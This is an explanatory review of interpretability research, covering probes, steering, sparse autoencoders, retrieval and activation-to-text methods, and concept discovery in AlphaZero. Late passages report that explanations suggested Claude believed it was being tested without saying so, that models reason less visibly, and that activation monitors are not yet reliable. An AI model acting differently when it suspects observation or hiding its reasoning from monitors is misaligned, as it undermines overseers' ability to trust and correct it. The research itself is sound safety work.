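Researchers call this the difference of means. In a layer with two units, for example, texts about baseball might average (5, 1) and other texts (1, 4). The difference is (4, −3), or (0.8, −0.6) after scaling to length 1. To detect baseball, researchers measure how far a new activation extends along this direction. An activation of (4, 2) scores 2, and one of (1, 3) scores −1. To steer the model towards baseball, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes. Adding five times the direction to (1, 4) gives (5, 1), the baseball average.

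A classifier trained on the same examples can find a different direction from the difference of means. Suppose unit 1 carries the concept plus some noise, and unit 2 carries only that same noise. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 cancels the noise and gives the best detector, so a classifier would learn a direction like (1, −1). The difference of means is (1, 0), because the noise averages out and the concept changes only unit 1. Steering along (1, −1) would also lower unit 2, which the concept doesn't affect, so a direction that detects a concept well may steer badly.

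An SAE has separate weights for the two jobs, since the encoder detects a feature and the decoder writes it back. For this reason Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the decoder's directions as the learned concepts. To steer, they set one feature's strength to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, all this reduces to

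new activation = x + (α − f_j) · d_j

where x is the original activation, f_j is the feature's current strength and d_j is its decoder direction. Raising a feature from 20 to 100 adds 80 times its direction. Both approaches therefore steer by adding a direction to the activations, and they differ in how they find it.

### The tests of 2025

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the approaches on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model wrote the labelled data, and each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive. The detection test included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For the concept of baseball, a difficult negative might be a text about bats, the animals.

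In the steering test, the models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work a concept into the answer. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is also 0, so a fluent, relevant answer that never mentions baseball scores 0.

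The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. On average it ranked a text with the concept above one without it 94 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for SAE features. For steering, asking the model to include the concept worked best, with a score of 0.89, and fine-tuning came next. The labelled direction from the difference of means again did better than SAE features, scoring 0.24 against 0.17, but neither steered the model well. Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering, and its steering score was much closer to that of fine-tuning.

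Each concept in the benchmark came from the description of a feature in the SAE under test, so the SAE always had a candidate feature. But a language model wrote the descriptions, and some may not have fitted their features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose features instead, detection rose to 92 per cent, but steering did not improve. Much of the gap in detection therefore came from poor matching of concepts to features, not from a lack of suitable features.

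*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied detection in conditions where SAE features ought to help. An ordinary probe has to learn a weight for every coordinate, which is difficult with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. A dictionary of ready-made concepts might make this easier, and SAE features did do better on some of the 113 datasets tested. But someone building a detector has to choose a method before seeing the test results, so the study compared two toolkits, one that picked the most promising of several ordinary probes and another that could also pick a probe on SAE features. The larger toolkit was not consistently better.

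Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a practical problem. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), the team trained probes to recognise harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on kinds of request absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about twenty features fitted them but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training SAEs on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

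This comparison seems to be stronger evidence against SAEs than AxBench, because the probe's features could be selected without relying on anyone's descriptions of them. It suggests that the SAE's reconstruction loses some information the detector needs, or that the SAE spreads this information over many features.

*Steering LLMs?* partly rebuts the steering results. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features had poor labels, so they relabelled them using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They counted a feature as predicting a post's tag if it was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They scored each feature-tag pair with a version of F1 that is comparable between common and rare tags, dropped features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

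Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights. Prompting was still better, though Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow instructions. The result shows that the dictionary contains some good steering directions. It is weaker evidence of how often a search for a given concept will succeed, because the 50 pairs were the best matches among many and the benchmark's LoRA score came from other concepts. The selection also required labelled posts, and anyone who has those can calculate a difference of means without training an SAE.

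### Concepts nobody had labelled

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results for SAEs but argue that these don't count against using SAEs for exploration, because they all concern concepts that people specified beforehand.

Their main example is generating hypotheses from text. Suppose a newspaper knows how many people clicked on each headline and wants to learn why. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025), Movva, Peng and colleagues train an SAE on embeddings that represent the meaning of whole headlines. They select the features that best predict clicks and have a language model describe them. The newspaper can then treat a description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" as a hypothesis and test it on new headlines.

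On real datasets, this method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as its competitors and used far less computation than methods that have a language model read the texts and propose explanations. It also found new patterns in two already well-studied collections, one of headlines and one of speeches in the US Congress.

This is good evidence that SAEs can find patterns in headlines and speeches that people have missed. It does not show that SAEs reveal how a network works, because a feature that predicts clicks is useful even if the embedding model does not use it. The method is trustworthy because its descriptions are tested on new headlines, where bad ones fail. Someone interpreting a network's activations often has no such check.

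### Searching without a dictionary

SAEs need a lot of training data, about a billion activations for the Gemma dictionaries. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) ask whether this training extracts anything that couldn't be looked up in the data directly. They compare an SAE to a database that lost some of its contents when it was compressed. A concept that was rare in the training text may be missing from the dictionary, and adding it requires retraining. Earlier work on refusals supports this concern, since SAEs trained on conversations captured a chat model's refusal direction better than SAEs trained on general web text.

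Their alternative, HARP, stores the activations themselves. The database holds 26 million of them, from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around the token that produced it. Given an unfamiliar activation, a language model acting as an agent works as follows:

1. Retrieve the stored activations most similar to the new one and read the texts they came from.
2. Look for a common theme, such as music, and average the activations that fit it to get a direction u.
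3. Remove that direction from the original activation a, using a′ = a − (a · u)u.
4. Search again with a′. If music no longer appears, accept the concept and look for the next one.

For example, let a be (4, 3) and let the music direction be (1, 0). Removing the music direction from a leaves (0, 3), and the next search might return texts about politics, a theme that the stronger musical one had hidden. If music keeps turning up, the agent can remove several directions instead of one. The agent never sees the text that produced the activation.

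Balasubramanian and Feizi tested this on 200 summaries of bills from the US Congress (BILLS) and 200 short Wikipedia passages (WIKI). They averaged the activations over each passage and used each method to name five main concepts. For the SAE, they ranked the active features by strength and rarity, and a language model turned the features' existing descriptions into an answer. Another language model judged how important the concepts were and how much of the passage's content they covered, once against the document and once against concepts people had written.

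HARP scored higher than the SAE on importance and coverage, on both datasets and by both standards. The reported coverage gains were 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. The SAE's answers were rarely repetitive but often vague.

Agreement between the two standards makes it less likely that the judging model merely rated HARP higher for its style. But other parts of the design favoured HARP. The original database contained so few legal texts that HARP did poorly on BILLS, so the researchers added some before the final comparison. They reasonably count this as an advantage of HARP, since extending a database is easy, but they gave the SAE no equivalent help. HARP's instructions also included examples of suitable concepts, such as "Law and Crime" and "Castles", which may have helped it match the annotators' level of generality. The SAE was also trained on single-token activations, while the test used averages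 over whole passages.

The general-purpose SAE in this test also differs from those of Movva and colleagues, who trained theirs on the collection they wanted to study. HARP's success therefore does not overturn their results, but it does show that a ready-made dictionary with automatic descriptions can be a poor way to discover what is in an activation, which was supposed to be its strength.

HARP also did better than the SAE on known concepts, in a test with ten concepts from AxBench. It ranked positive texts above negative ones 89 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the SAE. In steering, it scored 0.20 out of 2 and the SAE scored 0.02. For detection, the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences with and without the concept and takes the difference between their mean activations. This is the labelled method with a language model providing the labels, so the result mostly confirms AxBench's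 findings. It also suggests that labels are now easy to produce for any concept that someone can describe.

### Do the same features come back?

If an SAE uncovers the concepts that a network uses, training it again should uncover roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then paired features that pointed in similar directions. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. Top-k SAEs were less stable than those trained with a penalty on the sum of feature strengths. The 30 per cent agreement is lower than the roughly 50 per cent that Colin and colleagues found for two image models, though the dictionaries and matching rules differ.

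A feature found in only one run may still be meaningful. The network could contain far more concepts than one dictionary can hold, and each run would then return a different sample. Or the runs could divide the same concepts differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence of such divisions, including a feature for Einstein that a second SAE split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither description is wrong, but failing to find a feature for a concept doesn't show that the network lacks it, and a count of features isn't a count of the network's concepts.

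One response is to combine several SAEs. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gadgil, Lin and Lee tried two methods. Bagging trains SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions, while boosting trains each new SAE on whatever the previous ones failed to reconstruct. The combinations reproduced activations better, contained more varied features and were more stable than single SAEs, and they also helped detect concepts.

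Ensembles are less likely to miss a concept, but they give people more features to read. If two dictionaries of 1,000 features share 300, the combined list has 2,000 entries and 1,700 different features. Keeping only the 300 shared features would give a shorter and more reproducible list, but it would discard any real concept that one run missed.

Stability is also no guarantee of clarity. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, reported a problem that the usual averages hide. Most evaluations give every feature equal weight, although some features are far more active than others. They measure a feature's dominance on an input x as its share of the total activation:

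dominance_i(x) = |f_i(x)| / Σ_j |f_j(x)|

Suppose one feature has 40 per cent of the activation and an interpretability score of 0.3, while ten others have 6 per cent each and scores of 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.75, but weighting each score by activation gives 0.6, which better reflects how much of the activation a reader can understand.

Across hundreds of SAEs from several model families, the most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant, with other features pointing in nearly the same direction. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features typically provided 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and over 30 per cent in some SAEs. As with the duplicate NO₂ detectors in the graph network, removing one of several redundant features may reveal little about whether the model needs the concept.

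Making an SAE sparser may not help. In GPT-2 Small, sparser SAEs had more dominant features in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size. Zhang and Wang leave open whether stronger sparsity splits features into simpler parts or mainly silences the weaker ones. They also describe how a test can miss polysemanticity. A feature might respond to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but on only one token in 10,000. A random sample of text will probably mention neither, so it won't reveal that a description covering only Socrates is incomplete.

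A more radical objection is that researchers never needed the dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Almost no units in the last layer of InceptionV1 seemed interpretable, which Cammarata attributes to faults in the architecture and weak tools. The essay reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the units in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with the network's size and training data unchanged. Cammarata extends the argument to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of weights.

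The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and some results are hard to reconcile with it. In the weather model GraphCast, for example, an SAE feature identified cyclones far better than any single unit did. Still, if the claim about language models is true, researchers could study the network's own units, which don't change when someone trains another dictionary.

### Turning activations into text

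SAEs, probes and single units all return numbers that a person must interpret. Other tools skip this step by training a language model to describe activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a model on activations paired with questions and answers, so that people could ask about an activation in ordinary language. Activation oracles apply the same idea to a wider range of questions.

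Balasubramanian and Feizi compared an activation oracle with HARP and an SAE on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Given only an activation from before the model replied, the oracle found the word or a closely related one 80 per cent of the time, HARP 73 per cent and the SAE 51 per cent. Because HARP made only one search per activation, finding similar texts may be enough to achieve much of the oracle's success. On another task, identifying the gender a model assumed its user was, HARP scored 94 per cent, the oracle 91 and the SAE 72. The oracle did less well at listing concepts, because between a quarter and a third of its answers repeated an earlier one.

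Oracles learn from examples with known answers, which limits them much as labels limit a probe. Natural language autoencoders avoid this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation h into a text, and the second tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. The measure of success is

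variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that people can't understand. To discourage that, the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from its earlier writing. The explanations stayed readable and became more informative as training went on.

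In one case, the method found something nobody was looking for. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the requests into English but left the replies in other languages. An SAE could have shown that a feature for Russian was active, but the idea that Russian is the user's first language relates several concepts, which is harder to express as a list of features.

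The researchers also changed explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change too. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time, producing new endings such as "mouse" and "house". This method also finds a steering direction by subtraction, but from two texts instead of two sets of labelled examples.

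These explanations can also be false. For example, an explanation of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and confirm important findings by other means. Confirming a claim is harder when it concerns something the model never expresses. The explanations sometimes indicated that Claude believed it was being tested when it hadn't said so, and there is no record of its beliefs to check this against. The researchers could show only that such explanations were more common in tests than in real use, and less common when they made the tests more realistic.

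A false explanation in fluent text can be as convincing as a true one, a danger that numbers don't pose. A difference of means gives only a score for one concept, but anyone with labelled examples can measure how often that score is wrong.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have since changed direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, the approach that made SAEs prominent. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think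 and generalise.

Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so its output may reveal less about why it acted as it did. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain, but translating activations into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors built on such tools on models in use. They can catch problems that the written output doesn't show, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

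## Chess concepts in AlphaZero, known and new

Descriptions of activations can express only what people have words for, and most of the networks discussed so far learned from material that people wrote, labelled or captioned. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. If its network contains concepts that people also use, it did not learn them from people. It may also contain useful concepts that no player has a name for.

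Researchers used probes to find many familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero, most of them readable by the middle of the network. Five of the researchers and a new colleague later extracted unnamed concepts from AlphaZero's last layers and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then solved more puzzles of the same kind than before. The study had no control group, so the improvement may partly reflect practice or a general feel for AlphaZero's style.

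### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network has 20 convolutional blocks, each counted here as a layer. Each layer produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. After the last block, one branch gives a probability for each possible move and another predicts the result of the game. The search uses these outputs to explore continuations, concentrating on the promising ones. The network learns to predict the search's move choices and the final results, so stronger networks produce better games to learn from.

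### Familiar concepts, layer by layer

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in every layer at many points during training. They defined each concept as a function computed from the position, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Some functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. The researchers wrote another 116, including whether a pawn is pinned to the king and whether a player still has both bishops.

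The researchers trained a linear probe for each concept, layer and training step on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most of the probe's weights at zero. They scored probes for numerical concepts on new positions using r², the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, they rescaled accuracy in the same way, so 90 per cent accuracy gives a score of 0.8.

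Many concepts were hard to read in any layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, scores rose quickly from layer to layer and typically levelled off around layer 10. For Stockfish's overall assessment of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers choose a move or compute features outside their list. Other concepts followed different patterns in the trained network:

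| Concept | Readability from input to output |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces each player has | High everywhere, including the input |
| Whether the player to move can capture the queen | Rises over the early layers |
| Whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | Peak in an early layer, then drop sharply |
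| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low even at its peak |

The bishop pair concept was clearest in the middle to late layers very late in training, according to the summary in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

The architecture explains some of the early rise. Each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to connect a bishop in one corner with a queen in the opposite corner. A probe on the first layer can detect only short-range captures.

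The late drop in other concepts may occur because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because it keeps the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Either way, someone who examined only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

A network can represent a concept even when the probe for it scores low. For example, a channel might mark the square of any queen that can be captured. A probe limited to a few weights will cover the squares where this happens most often and miss the rest, although the network represents all of them. Pawn concepts scored especially badly, perhaps because there are many pawns and the penalty on weights makes it harder for the probe to track them all.

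In 12 of the most extreme errors, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for the capture because its search automatically looks further ahead during exchanges, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently does account for it.

The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's assessment of a position from human concepts alone. By 128,000 training steps, the weights for the pieces had approached the values beginners learn. Material mattered first, while king safety and mobility became important later. Probes of a second training run showed very similar patterns. The evidence is still correlational because the researchers did not change a concept in the activations to see whether AlphaZero's moves changed.

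In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in deeper layers. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But the deeper layers may hold less information about the position and more about the chosen move, so the decline alone does not show that new concepts have replaced the human ones.

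### Searching without a list of concepts

McGrath and colleagues also applied non-negative factorisation to each layer, which gave 36 factors per layer and 720 in total. To interpret a factor, they plotted its strength on every square for 50 random positions.

Several early factors were easy to recognise. One in the first layer showed diagonal moves of up to three squares, and related factors in later layers extended them further. A factor in layer 3 counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. But most factors in later layers remained unexplained. The researchers suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that activations in late layers may no longer correspond to the squares they are drawn on, or that the patterns may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

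They also followed individual units from layer to layer. One responded to opposing pawns in the centre in all 20 layers. Another first detected an enemy bishop on a central square, then an enemy pawn there, and finally a knight attacking that square. Each block in AlphaZero adds to the activations it receives, which makes a unit more likely to keep its meaning across layers, but that meaning can still change with depth.

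A model design closer to the structure of chess may make discovered features easier to understand. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced a transformer that researchers can interpret square by square. The paper reports features for well-known concepts such as forks and pins, as well as for less familiar patterns.

### Finding a concept in a choice between two plans

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had but people lacked. They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. These positions probably require something the network learned late in training.

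For each position, the search provides a preferred line of play and rejected alternatives. The researchers assume that a concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction v in a layer's activations. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines, they look for the v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every step t

The concept must be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the alternative at every step, and minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values keeps v to a few units. This optimisation problem is convex, so an algorithm can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local one. A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a usable version has to require a positive gap between the two lines.

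Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and a layer has three units. The table shows how much higher each unit is in the preferred line than in the rejected one:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first move | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| After the second move | 2 | −1 | 3 |

The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 after both moves. Units 2 and 3 each favour the rejected line at one step, and including them would only increase the sum.

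Schut and colleagues add conditions by comparing the preferred line with alternatives that branch off at later moves. They also reverse the inequality to find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. They drop the comparison if two lines are about equally good, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The vector v has 16,384 weights and far fewer conditions to meet, so some v will usually fit any one position. Many of the resulting vectors therefore describe only the position they came from or a concept players already know.

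#### Which layers

To decide where to look, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They then calculated the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions they span.

| Layer | Grandmasters' games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| 19, the last in the main stack | 7,857 | 8,269 |
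| 20 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 |
| 23, in the branch that chooses moves | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Schut and colleagues chose layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games occupied about 5 and 3 per cent more directions than human games did. They treat this as a sign of concepts missing from human play, though an extra direction need not correspond to a concept that anyone could recognise. They considered only late layers, which they expected to hold more complex concepts and to influence the choice of move more, so the results do not show whether earlier layers also contain new concepts.

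### Two filters

The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are other positions where the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They take an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final network in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. This "student" trains on some of the prototypes until its move probabilities resemble the final network's. If the concept is teachable, the student should also choose the right move more often in prototypes it hasn't seen.

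The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these students improved less than those trained on prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes produced as much improvement as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions, so the prototypes may have taught some general chess skill as well as the concept. Filtering the candidate concepts this way removed 97.6 per cent of them.

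The second filter measures novelty. The researchers reduce the activations from human games to k basic directions, h₁ to h_k, and those from AlphaZero's games to another k, a₁ to a_k. They then compare how well each set can rebuild the concept:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The coefficients β and γ minimise each error. For example, let v be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the main direction is (1, 0) in human games and (0, 1) in AlphaZero's. With k = 1, the human direction leaves an error of 0.64 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.36, so the novelty is 0.28. A concept passes only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every k tested. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

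The score is objective, but it measures novelty relative to a sample of games. Grandmasters could understand an idea they rarely play, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were four grandmasters who had all held the world championship. Each worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each person, in three phases:

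1. Solve about four puzzles per concept.
2. Study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
3. Solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
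| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved. Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 47 per cent of the new puzzles afterwards. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses, counted in whole puzzles, imply a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.3. The average gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

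One puzzle shows what the grandmasters were trying to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Without the advanced pawn, White would have been losing. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice is unusual. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

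The grandmasters could learn from examples without seeing a name or description of a concept, much as people in the forced-choice experiments could predict a unit's behaviour without putting its pattern into words. The researchers could describe this particular concept only loosely, as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve the placement of one's own pieces. After discovering it, they also measured how its vector related to those of labelled concepts, including control of space and recapturing pieces, which helped them describe it.

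### Did they learn the concepts?

The grandmasters may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The paper describes no control group, so practice with difficult puzzles could account for some of the gain. Seeing the solutions may also have encouraged them to consider quiet or strange-looking moves in general. Because the correct answer was always AlphaZero's choice, a better sense of its style would raise their scores even if they learned nothing about a particular concept.

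Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that top players already search for unusual ideas, so such hints should affect them less than weaker players. This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Their experiment with student networks gives some reason for doubt, since training on one concept's prototypes also improved play in random positions. People can also learn from machines without concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after superhuman programs introduced unconventional strategies.

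A fairer test would show one group solutions that illustrate a concept and another group solutions from equally difficult AlphaZero games, then give both groups the same new puzzles. If the first group did better, general practice could not explain the difference. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a 2025 proposal for teaching people machine concepts through conversation, suggests a more direct measure, in which people predict whether a given concept is present in new positions. For Schut and colleagues' concepts, a computer can check these predictions by testing whether the concept's vector separates the preferred and rejected lines. Someone who had only learned to expect surprising moves would struggle to tell one concept from another.

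It is also unclear how far the concepts apply beyond standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues point out that the study used only standard positions. The transformer they examined plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting places. Chess960 puzzles could test whether AlphaZero's concepts, and the grandmasters' understanding of them, depend on familiar piece arrangements.
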